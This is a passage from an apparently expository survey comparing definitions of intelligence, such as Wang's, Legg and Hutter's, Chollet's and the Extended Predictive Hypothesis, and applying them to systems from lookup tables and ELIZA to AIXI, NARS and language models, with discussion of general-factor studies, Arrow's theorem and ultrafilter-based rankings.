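| IQ score | Easy to test and well established for people | Scaled to human results, and easy to train a machine for |
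| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers use benchmarks | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| Maximising reward | Simple | Rewards for people and machines are hard to compare |
| Adapting to the environment | Wide support among experts | Too broad, since viruses and tardigrades also adapt |
| Learning efficiency | Looks at the process, not only the result | Would make children more intelligent than adults |
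| Predicting | Explains a lot and can be tested | Does not explain how predictions lead to benefits |

The support for adaptation comes from Monett and Lewis's survey, in which 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the other eight.

Joseph Chen proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis to repair the last definition. It defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Chen calls the second ability gainability. Chen also distinguishes spontaneous from reactive predictions, and uses these ideas to account for creativity, learning and planning.

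The paper rejects some rival definitions for poor reasons. Chollet's definition divides by experience, so a machine that needs hundreds of thousands of examples gets a lower score. The paper instead describes the definition as assuming unlimited data, and objects that machines would score far higher than people because they can memorise that many examples quickly. It also groups Legg and Hutter's measure with definitions based on adaptation and criticises the group for neglecting planning, although an agent can only do well on their measure by planning for future reward.

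The weakest part of the hypothesis is the idea of benefit, which seems to bring back problems the paper finds in other definitions. One of the paper's thought experiments puts an ordinary person inside a robot with superhuman strength and speed. The person can now solve more problems but is no more intelligent, which counts against defining intelligence as problem-solving. But the person can also benefit more from the same predictions. Benefits may also be as hard to compare between people and machines as rewards are.

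A ranking also needs a rule for combining the two abilities. Suppose one farmer forecasts rain correctly on 90% of days but rarely acts on the forecasts, while another is right on 70% of days and saves every harvest. Which farmer is more intelligent depends on how much weight the rule gives to prediction and to benefit.

### Verdicts on the comparison systems

Few of the verdicts below appear in the proposals themselves. Zhan and colleagues tested language models but none of the other comparison systems. Choi classified lookup tables, chess engines, language models and the human brain, and Chattopadhyay scored GPT-5 and an expert human. The other verdicts come from applying the proposed definitions.

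| System | Survival Game | Intelligence density | Thermodynamic measure | Extended Predictive Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No failures on what it stores | Close to zero | Level with the expert if it stores excellent sentences | Very low |
| ELIZA | Limited | Rises without limit unless replies must be correct | Low | Very low |
| Chess engine | Unmeasured | Knows chess, according to Choi | Unmeasured | High in chess only |
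| AIXI | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | Very high |
| NARS | Unmeasured | Depends on whether its memory counts | Unmeasured | Depends on what it has learned |
| Frozen language model | Limited in most tasks | Knows its domains | 1.170 for GPT-5 | Predicts text well, benefit unclear |
| Language-model agent | Unmeasured | About the same as its model | Unmeasured | Higher than the model |
| Adult human | Unmeasured | Knows its domains | 1.196 for an expert | High |

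The proposals classify a frozen language model differently. It is at the bottom level, Limited, in most of the Survival Game's tasks, in the same class as the human brain according to Choi, and just below an expert human on Chattopadhyay's scale. Nobody has put people through the Survival Game's procedure, so its result doesn't show that they are ahead of the model. Zhan and colleagues accept that humans may not be Autonomous in every task, and a person asked to guess the next word of a stranger's essay might well be Limited too.

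The proposals' results differ even more for the lookup table. Its density is almost zero, yet it never fails on a stored question and can match an expert writer on the thermodynamic measure. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) proposes another single scale, by which a system that only memorises can still be intelligent.

ELIZA's density rises because the program builds replies from the user's words, so new inputs keep producing new outputs from the same short list of rules.

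Choi's formula requires a program length, which AIXI lacks because it is not a program. A computable approximation could be very short and have a high density. AIXI does best under the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, because it predicts as well as its observations allow and chooses actions for their expected reward.

Intelligence density gives no credit for learning. Choi treats notes on paper and text in a model's input as external working space, so an agent's stored notes need not add to its description length, but they don't make it more intelligent either. If the beliefs that NARS acquires count as part of the system, its description gets longer as it learns, which can lower its density. Choi leaves the acquisition of new abilities to later work and suggests that universal intelligence may be a better measure of that process.

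## The verdicts side by side and the causes of disagreement

The table below sets the eight systems against thirteen definitions. A letter after each verdict shows what supports it:

- M is a published measurement, or a placement by the people who proposed the definition.
- C is a consequence of the definition, which a reader can check by reasoning.
- D is a contested interpretation, where the verdict depends on a choice that informed people make differently.

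A dash means that nobody has published a measurement and the definition alone does not determine the verdict. "Lookup table" refers to the one that stores conversation, and "adaptation under scarcity" is Wang's definition.

| Definition | Lookup table | ELIZA | Chess engine | AIXI | NARS | Frozen model | Agent | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Passes (C) | Fails (M) | Fails or no verdict (D) | No verdict (C) | Fails when new (C) | Passes with a persona (M) | – | Sets the standard (C) |
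| Block's requirement | Not intelligent (C) | Not intelligent (C) | Not excluded (C) | Not excluded (C) | Not excluded (C) | Not excluded (C) | Not excluded (C) | Intelligent (C) |
| Universal intelligence | Low (C) | Very low (C) | Very low (C) | Maximum on its own machine (C) | – | No verdict without a reward (D) | – | Level with Q-learning (M) |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | None (C) | None (C) | None (C) | No strict verdict (C) | – | Some (D) | High if training is ignored (D) | High (C) |
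| Adaptation under scarcity | Not intelligent (C) | Not intelligent (C) | Not intelligent (C) | Not intelligent (C) | Intelligent (C) | Only within a conversation (D) | Partly (D) | Intelligent (C) |
| AGI score | High on typed tests (C) | Near zero (C) | Near zero (C) | No verdict (C) | Near zero when new (C) | 57% for GPT-5 (M) | Up to 10 points more (D) | Usually below 100% (C) |
| Levels of AGI | Depends on what counts as AI (D) | Emerging, narrow (C) | Exceptional or Superhuman, narrow (M) | No verdict (C) | Emerging at most when new (C) | Emerging (M) | Emerging or higher (D) | Emerging or Competent (D) |
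| Gignac and Szodorai | Achievement at most (C) | Not intelligent (C) | Achievement (C) | No verdict (C) | Intelligent at new tasks it masters (C) | Mostly achievement (D) | Depends on the tasks (D) | Intelligent (C) |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI (C) | Not AGI (C) | Not AGI (C) | No verdict (C) | Not AGI (C) | Not AGI (C) | Unsettled (D) | Not met (C) |
| Survival Game | No failures on what it stores (C) | Limited (C) | – | No verdict (C) | – | Mostly Limited (M) | – | – |
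| Intelligence density | Near zero (C) | Rises unless replies must be correct (D) | Knows chess (D) | No verdict (C) | Depends on its memory (D) | Knows its domains (C) | Same as its model (C) | Knows its domains (C) |
| Thermodynamic measure | Up to expert level (C) | Low (C) | – | No verdict (C) | – | 1.170 (D) | – | 1.196 (D) |
| Extended Predictive Hypothesis | Very low (C) | Very low (C) | High in chess only (C) | Very high (C) | Depends on learning (D) | Good at text, benefit unclear (D) | Above its model (D) | High (C) |

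Only seven of the 104 entries are measurements or placements, and four of those concern the frozen language model. Some published figures count as contested because their meaning is in doubt. For example, the agent did score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but researchers disagree about whether its training should count against it.

Of the 21 contested entries, 13 concern the language model or the agent. Many definitions assume a system that pursues goals in an environment, but Ng observes that generative AI often has no clear separation between agent and environment. Testers then have to supply the missing parts, and they do so differently. Eight definitions give AIXI no verdict, mostly because nobody can run it. ELIZA gets the most uniform verdicts and does badly under almost every definition.

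### Studies that apply several definitions

No published study appears to classify a varied set of systems under several definitions. Most work compares definitions in the abstract, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* does with six, or applies one definition to many systems, as Zhan and colleagues did with the Survival Game. Two papers from 2023 come closer, but both cover only language models.

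In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) reviews five conceptions of general intelligence and comments on models such as GPT-4 under most of them.

| Conception | Intelligence means | Goertzel on the models of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Doing most of the work people do for pay | Could come quite close, with better grounding in reality and suitable interfaces |
| Psychological | Having several separate intelligences, such as linguistic, musical and spatial | Strong in language, mediocre to hopeless in the rest |
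| Mathematical | Earning reward across all environments | Unclear against one person, vastly below humanity as a whole |
| Adaptationist | Adapting with limited resources | Can adapt to fairly small variations on the training data, far less than people can |
| System-theoretic | Remaining an individual while growing into something new | No direct verdict, but a different aim from that of most current AI |

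The same models are therefore close to the goal under one conception and far from it under another. Goertzel gives only a sentence or two of reasoning for each, with no measurements. His comparison also shifts from people doing their jobs to the whole of humanity, so part of the difference in results comes from the change of reference group. He also briefly discusses a finite approximation of AIXI, which he says would maximise reward very well but could be built with little individuality or ability to transform itself.

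*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) defines intelligence at three nested levels. Immediate intelligence is choosing the best action now, given the system's perceptions, memories and goals. Cumulative intelligence adds lifelong learning. Full-spectrum intelligence adds ten further features of human intelligence, including awareness, feelings and collaboration.

Rosenbloom argues that a language model has immediate intelligence only for its one explicit goal, producing the most probable next word. If it also serves the user's goals well, that is a side effect of how training stored its memories. It approximates cumulative intelligence, because it learned a great deal but stopped learning before anyone used it. At the full-spectrum level, Rosenbloom considers the model a very good approximation to a general agent, in some ways broader than any person, but finds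 no feelings or purposes in it, since nothing matters to it. The same levels would separate a chess engine, which chooses well but never learns, from NARS, which always learns but starts with hardly any skill.

Surveys have taken the opposite approach, asking about many systems without giving a definition. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) asked 98 AI researchers whether six technologies were based on AI. The share who at least somewhat agreed was 93% for Apple's assistant Siri, 80% for automated licence-plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photos, 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, 11% for an infrared camera and 0% for binoculars. The researchers were sharply divided only on the Roomba. A second survey asked 86 researchers which kind of definition they preferred. About two-thirds chose one that compares a machine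 with an ideal of correct reasoning or successful action, and most of the others chose one that compares it with people. Researchers can thus agree on most cases without sharing a definition. But they were judging whether a technology uses AI, which is easier than judging whether it is intelligent.

Højer and colleagues asked respondents which of nine kinds of entity were intelligent. Nearly all counted adult humans. Cats and ants ranked above every artificial system, and amoebas ranked below language models. Respondents each applied their own notion of intelligence, so the ranking does not show which definitions they used.

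### Ability, tasks and resources

Seven choices account for most of the disagreements in the table. Each can reverse the order of two systems.

One cause of disagreement is whether a definition measures present ability or the rate of learning. GPT-5 scores 57% on the AGI score, and a new NARS would score close to zero. Under Wang's definition NARS ranks higher, because it keeps learning, while GPT-5 returns to the same state for each new conversation. Wang calls a test static if it uses the score itself and dynamic if it uses how fast the score rises over a period. He attributes a system's skills mainly to its "nurture" and its intelligence mainly to its "nature". The two rankings compare different properties, so they conflict only if both properties are called intelligence.

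The weight given to each task can also change the ranking. Suppose a chess engine scores 100 on chess and 0 on written questions, while a language model scores 30 and 80. If chess and written questions count equally, the model leads by 55 to 50. If chess counts for 60%, the engine leads by 60 to 50. Universal intelligence sets its weights by a formula, but *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) suggests that the formula may put too much weight on the simplest tasks.

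Even when all environments have equal weight, their results can be combined in different ways. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) treats environments as voters in an election between agents. Its voting rules are more abstract than a simple majority, but a majority vote is enough to show how voting differs from adding up rewards. Suppose agent A earns 0.5 in each of nine environments and nothing in a tenth, while agent B earns 0.4 in each of the nine and 1 in the tenth. A wins the vote by nine to one, but B has the higher total, 4.6 against 4.5. The paper adds that if environments can also give negative rewards, the ranking should depend on how risk-averse the person comparing the agents is.

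The sharpest reversal in the table comes from whether a definition counts resources. On AIXI's own reference machine, AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence, so NARS cannot score higher. Under Wang's definition, NARS is intelligent and AIXI is not. The issue also arises for real machines. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) notes the criticism that AI systems achieve their results with vastly more resources than a human brain has.

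Definitions that count resources may count different ones. Wang is concerned with knowledge, time and memory. Chollet's formula lowers a system's score for using more information but not for using more computation, and Choi's intelligence density gives a lower score to a system with a larger program and more data. A small program that searches for a year before it answers would therefore do well on Choi's measure, could do well on Chollet's, and would be useless in Wang's real-time setting.

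### Humanlikeness and internal process

A change that makes a system more humanlike can also make it worse at its task. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a chess machine might be identified in an imitation game because it plays much better than a person, so deliberate mistakes could help it. If a copy of Deep Blue made an occasional plausible blunder, judges who saw only the moves would take it for a person more often than they would the original, but the original would win most games between the two.

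The choice of definition affects regulation. Krafft and colleagues found that 57% of the definitions in AI policy documents compared machines with human thought or behaviour, whereas most researchers preferred ideal standards. They argue that human comparisons fit hypothetical future machines best, while definitions based on function cover more of the technology already in use. A law that defined AI by its likeness to humans could easily miss existing systems such as licence-plate readers.

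Block's lookup table ranks above a language model when judged by behavior, but below it when a definition also considers internal process. GPT-4o with a minimal prompt lost most of its imitation games, and the table would do far better until its stored conversations ran out. Yet Block's definition rules out the table as intelligent, but not GPT-4o. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls his position "psychologism" and adds that GPT-4 can seem to philosophers like a thought experiment come to life.

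A requirement of this kind has to refer to how the system works. Molina notes that people often call a system intelligent because it contains a neural network or some other AI method. He objects that this is circular, since researchers called the methods AI because they had designed them to produce intelligent behaviour. It also ignores whether the system solves any problems.

### Boundaries, reference groups and thresholds

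What counts as part of the system matters most for language-model agents. When both models run in ARC Prize's standard program, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If the provider's own settings count as part of the system, Astra leads with a perfect score, though nobody has yet tested Fable with its provider's settings.

*Extended Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence belongs to an agent in a context, not to the agent alone. On this view, Astra with a different memory setting is a different bearer of intelligence. Taken strictly, this would rule out any comparison, since even a new way of scoring changes the context. To make comparison possible, the paper proposes holding some features fixed and letting others vary. ARC Prize's standard program holds features fixed in this way when models are compared. But somebody still has to decide which features to fix, which raises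 the boundary problem again.

The thought experiment about a person inside a powerful robot suggests a different answer. *On the universal definition of intelligence* holds that the robot adds no intelligence because the person controls it. This argument is convincing when one part makes all the decisions, but less so for an agent whose surrounding program controls what the model remembers.

Changing the reference group can reverse how two systems rank, even when the systems don't change. Suppose one program knows a few hundred words of Finnish, and another adds columns of figures better than 80% of adults. Fewer than one adult in a thousand speaks Finnish, so the Finnish program is above the 99th percentile of all adults and ranks first. "Levels of AGI" requires comparison with people who have the skill. By that standard the Finnish program ranks second because it beats almost no Finnish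 speakers, while the adding program stays near the 80th percentile because most adults can add.

Thresholds have similar effects. In Chollet's formula, a learner that reaches 80% skill very efficiently scores zero if the required level is 90%. Zhan and colleagues object that many tests treat human ability as an upper limit. This hides differences above the human level, so a small difference in some other ability may decide which of two systems ranks first.

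### Wang's five types of definition

Wang sorts definitions by how they require a computer to resemble a person. He describes the computer and the person each by three sequences over a period of time: the percepts it receives (P), its internal states (S), and its actions (A). A lower-case letter stands for a single percept or action, and ≈ means "similar to". The subscripts C and H stand for the computer and the human.

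| Type | What must be similar | Typical project | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | P, S and A | Simulating the brain | Leaves no room for intelligence without a brain like ours |
| Behaviour | P and A | Passing the Turing test | An intelligent alien would fail |
| Capability | One percept and one action: p_C ≈ p_H and a_C ≈ a_H | Solving a hard practical problem | Does not say which problems need intelligence |
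| Function | The rule f in a = f(p), from one percept to one action | Building modules for learning, planning or vision | Separately built functions are hard to combine |
| Principle | The rule F in A = F(P), from a whole history to all the actions | Finding general laws of rational behaviour | Intelligence may be too varied for a neat law |

Suppose the human is a doctor. Under a structure definition, the computer must go through the same changes of state as the doctor's brain. Under a behaviour definition, it must talk and act like the doctor, including her hesitations. A capability definition requires only that it prescribe the right drug for a given patient. A function definition requires it to map symptoms to diagnoses much as the doctor does, for any patient. Under a principle definition, it must learn from its patients the way the doctor does, so it might still qualify if experience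 with different patients led it to treat the same illness differently.

Wang argues that each definition captures human intelligence from a different viewpoint, so machines built to fit different definitions will differ from one another. He compares this to Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, which looks like a range from the front and a cliff from the side. Many researchers instead expect the approaches to meet, or to turn out to be parts of one whole, like the parts of the elephant in the parable of the blind men. Even a perfect brain simulation might not behave like a person, Wang argues, because human behaviour also depends on a body and on human experience.

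The notation captures three of the seven causes. The first is internal process, written as S, which only structure definitions compare. The second is likeness to humans, which structure and behaviour definitions require most strictly and the other types more loosely. The third is the contrast between ability and learning. It corresponds roughly to the difference between capability definitions, which concern single moments, and principle definitions, which cover a whole history.

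Wang's typology doesn't cover the other four causes of disagreement. Wang places his own definition and Hutter's in the same type, principle, although they give opposite verdicts on AIXI. Nothing in P, S or A records how much computation a system used. The notation also doesn't weight different problems or specify whether C includes a model's notes and tools. H stands for people in general, so it doesn't specify which people a system is compared with, and ≈ has no threshold for how similar the two must be.

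Another difficulty with H is that every type defines intelligence as resemblance to a human, which does not fit universal intelligence. AIXI's rule F is the best possible one, and people do not follow it. The distinction between human and ideal standards that Krafft and colleagues borrowed from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig handles this case better, but it does not distinguish ability from learning.

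Wang also concludes that AI systems built on very different understandings of intelligence cannot be meaningfully compared. This warning applies to anyone who calls one system more intelligent than another without saying by which definition. It goes too far if it means that a definition can be applied only to machines designed to satisfy it, because Wang himself judges AIXI by a definition that its designer rejects and gets a clear result.

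### Facts, tests and definitions

People who disagree about a machine may disagree about the facts, about how to test a definition they share, or about the definition itself. Asking what would end the dispute helps to tell these apart. Whether ELIZA really wins more imitation games than GPT-4o with a minimal prompt is a question of fact that a few thousand more games would answer. Other factual disagreements can be settled by checking a source. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the Levels of AGI framework puts current systems at Competent narrow AI and not at any level of AGI, but the table by Morris and colleagues that sets out the framework lists ChatGPT as Emerging AGI.

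In disagreements over tests, people accept the same definition but dispute how to measure it. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 both aim to measure skill-acquisition efficiency, yet GPT-5.5 did very well on the first and scored almost nothing on the second. Running either test more times would not show which is the better measure. Wang and Hutter, by contrast, disagree about the definition, so they can agree on every equation in AIXI and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

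| Reversal | Cause | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA and GPT-4o with a minimal prompt | Too few games | Facts |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | System boundary | Test |
| The Finnish program and the adding program | Reference group | Test |
| Chess engine and language model | Task weights | Test, if both sides agree that breadth matters |
| GPT-5 and a new NARS | Ability or learning | Definition |
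| AIXI and NARS | Resources | Definition |
| Deep Blue and its blundering copy | Likeness to humans | Definition |
| Lookup table and GPT-4o | Internal process | Definition |

The disagreement in the survey by Højer and colleagues is hard to classify. It seems at first to be about facts, because most respondents accepted reasoning, generalisation and adaptability as criteria but split almost evenly on whether the language models of the time met them, with between 54% and 59% saying that the models lacked each one.

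But most respondents also thought that no adequate test of intelligence exists, and only 37% supported even the most popular option, tests of generalisation. Much of the split may therefore be about what would count as evidence. Højer and colleagues add that respondents may have understood words such as "reasoning" differently, which would make the split partly a dispute over definitions. The answers about what models lack are also less reliable than they look. Only 53% said that language models lack embodiment, although a chatbot has no body, so an unticked box did not always mean that the respondent thought the models had the feature.

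A dispute about facts can also become a dispute about definitions as people learn more. An argument about how efficiently a model learns a new game may begin with disagreement over how the model was trained. Even if the developers published everything, the two sides might still disagree about where to draw the line between strategies and knowledge in Chollet's definition.

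## Whether the measures share a common factor or can be combined

Two measures can classify systems differently and still rank them in the same order, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do with temperatures despite giving different numbers. If the definitions of intelligence did this, the choice between them would matter less. AIXI and NARS show that the definitions don't fully agree on the order, and most classifications of the other comparison systems are not measurements, so nobody can check how far the agreement goes. But researchers have scores for hundreds of language models on the same tests, and those tests rank the models in much the same order.

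### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, the positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a single underlying ability, which he called *g*, for general intelligence.

To look for a general factor, a researcher makes a table with one row per person and one column per test, rescales the tests so that their scores vary equally, and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. The simplest method finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. Its share of the total variance shows how well one number summarizes the whole table. If K tests all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. For four tests that correlate at 0.5, it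 is 62.5%. For four unrelated tests it is still 25%, so a share means little without the number of tests. To decide whether a second component is real, researchers usually check whether it is larger than random data of the same size would produce.

Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each. Kearns (2026) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal components treat all variance as common and so include each test's measurement error, while a factor model separates that error out.

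Neither method shows why the tests correlate. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small processes, and that tests will correlate if they share some of them, even without a general ability. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar objection to AI researchers who assume that *g* causes human performance and then look for the same cause in machines.

### Evidence from language models

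*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, looks for a general factor in 39 language models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Krakauer collected their published scores on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounts for 90% of the variance, partly because newer models do better at everything. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's upward trend over time, the share fell to 77%, and every correlation between benchmarks remained positive.

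Krakauer also split the models by release date, using four of the five benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the fall after early 2024 to specialisation. Developers had all been building larger models of the same kind, then began to train some of them to reason at length or use tools. The last row does not support this, because four models with random scores on four tests would average a first component of about 60%. With three models the figure is over 70%, so the first row shows little either. The drop from 92% to 80% is better evidence, but it depends on only 15 models. Krakauer found no statistically significant second factor in any group large enough to test.

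Larger samples also contain a strong general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and mathematics. The average correlation between tests was 0.73 (0.45 to 0.50 in people), and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance (40% to 50% in people). They had also expected four narrower factors from CHC theory, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

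Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor is stronger in models than in people partly because models don't get tired, so they can take much longer tests, which measure more reliably. Among the tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also all verbal or mathematical, and a narrow set of tests inflates the general factor. They call what they found artificial general ability because they could not tell whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement. A general factor also does not show that a system is highly capable, since a group of very weak models could have a factor as strong as that of a group of very capable ones.

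The most recent large study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, and the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Even with a correlation this high, two benchmarks would rank about one pair of systems in five in opposite orders, if the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions. Two typical mental tests would do the same for about one pair of people in three.

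Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in systems' scores on Zhu's general factor. Zhu also tested whether one number is enough by using other benchmarks to predict results on four benchmarks of professional or agentic work. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant with linear methods, which predicted best, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees. A single ranking of language models therefore captures most of what these benchmarks measure, though it may miss a little.

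Researchers disagree about what other factors there are. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60, and notes that the number depends partly on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a second component that another researcher named "Claudiness". It combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

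Averaging can hide specialisation too. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares 16 systems on tasks for AI agents. One component explains 67% of the variance between whole benchmarks but only 32% between individual tasks. A system's overall results are therefore a weaker guide to how it will do on a particular task than the agreement between benchmarks suggests.

### Systems outside the sample

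All of this evidence comes from language models, which have similar designs, overlapping training data, and developers who aim at the same benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their 3,862 models to remove near-copies, and got much the same results with less strict selections. But removing near-copies does not make the remaining models independent, because models with different names and sizes may still have learned from the same text.

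Adding a single system of a different kind can make a general factor disappear from the results. Suppose three language models score 10, 20 and 30 on chess and 20, 40 and 60 on written questions. The correlation between the two tests is 1, so a general factor describes the three models perfectly. If a chess engine that scores 100 on chess and 0 on written questions is added, the correlation becomes −0.63, and the general factor no longer appears.

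Chollet makes a related point using physical fitness as an analogy. People's results on different physical tests would probably all correlate, which would give a general factor of physical ability. This factor would describe differences between people, but it wouldn't show that the human body suits every possible physical task.

NARS also raises the problem that the benchmarks in these studies mostly measure present ability, so their agreement does not show whether they would agree with a test of how fast a system keeps learning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The benchmarks may therefore agree partly because developers wrote similar tests.

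Hernández-Orallo's sequence test and the contest in which models imitated one another both broadly agreed with ordinary benchmarks. This is a little evidence that different kinds of measure agree, but again only for language models.

### Capability and generality

A general factor describes a group of systems, so it cannot show how general any one of them is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes two measures for a single system. Capability is how far the system gets as tasks become harder, and generality is how consistently it solves the tasks below that level. A completely general system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

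Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve ψ(h). To measure generality, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate M, the area under the curve h × ψ(h), which is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. The spread is √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1 divided by the spread. They also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1.

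The table applies this to four imaginary systems on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

| System | What it solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |
| D | Everything up to 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A, B and C are equally capable, but only A is reliable on easy tasks. D is as general as A but less capable.

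Capability and generality also differ in real results. On letter-series puzzles, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested, because they solved some hard series and failed simple ones that followed other patterns. A group can also contain very general individuals without having a strong general factor. When 496 people solved 23 mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some individuals were very general.

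These measures do not require a comparison group if difficulty is based on a property of the task itself, such as the number of items to remember. This is an advantage for AI because anyone can add copies of a program to a sample. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that enough copies of a narrow specialist would make the other systems the unusual ones.

The results depend on how the researcher defines difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers. When they defined difficulty by how many similar flowers belonged to another species, a neural network was the most capable and a kind of decision tree the most general. When they defined it by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, a linear classifier was the most capable and a support vector machine the most general. The measures also don't always match intuition.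 On a set of simple reward tasks, Q-learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

If the measures disagree, one way to combine them is to let each one vote. Suppose three tests rank three systems as follows.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Tests 1 and 3 rank X above Y, tests 1 and 2 rank Y above Z, and tests 2 and 3 rank Z above X. Each system therefore ranks below another on two of the three tests, so majority rule puts no system first. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

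Such cycles occur in real benchmark results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models on logic questions by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found such cycles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. But accuracy, speed and brevity often conflict, so cycles should be rarer among tests that correlate as strongly as those in Zhu's study.

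Averaging each system's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a system can then change the order of the others. On world history questions, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average rank on the same three criteria, and Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2 as a sixteenth model, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, although no existing model's results had changed. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

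In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is a general problem. With at least three systems and a finite number of tests greater than one, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these requirements:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings the tests might produce.
- It always gives a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every test ranks X above Y, the combined ranking does too.
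- The order of X and Y depends only on how each test ranks those two, not on any third system.
- No single test always decides the result.

Majority voting breaks the requirement to avoid cycles. Average ranks break the requirement to ignore third systems.

Gordienko and colleagues argue that benchmark designers can give up the first requirement, because real tests do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be placed on a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each test has one top-ranked model and the others rank lower the further they are from it in either direction. With ties settled by a fixed rule, this condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria the researchers examined. A perfect general factor would be simpler still, because every test would produce the same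 ranking.

### Elections among environments

Arrow's theorem applies to a finite number of voters, but Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence covers infinitely many environments. Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* uses this difference to compare agents through an election in which the environments are the voters. The result depends on which sets of environments count as winning blocs.

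An ultrafilter is a list of winning blocs that follows four rules. The empty set never wins. Adding environments to a winning bloc gives another winning bloc. If two blocs win, the environments they share also form a winning bloc. For any set of environments, either that set or all the rest must win.

The third rule prevents cycles. If A beats B throughout one winning bloc and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment the two blocs share, and by the third rule those shared environments are also a winning bloc. Majority voting among the three tests above does not satisfy this rule. Tests 1 and 3 rank X above Y, and tests 1 and 2 rank Y above Z, but the two pairs share only test 1, which is not a majority.

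With finitely many environments, the four rules would make one environment a dictator, meaning that it alone would determine every comparison. With infinitely many, an ultrafilter can avoid this, and the method then meets Arrow's other requirements. Alexander uses the method to prove general results, including one about teams that act as their first or second member depending on their first observation. If each member of one such team is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another, then so is the whole team. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same method because its authors could not prove the results they wanted with Legg and Hutter's measure.

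The method is of no use for ranking real systems. Mathematicians have proved that there are ultrafilters in which no single environment decides the ranking, but also that nobody can specify one. Such an ultrafilter never lets a finite set of environments decide the ranking either, so an agent could beat another on every task in every benchmark ever built and still rank below it. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Alexander accepts this because different ultrafilters may measure different kinds of intelligence.

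### Scores with comparable units

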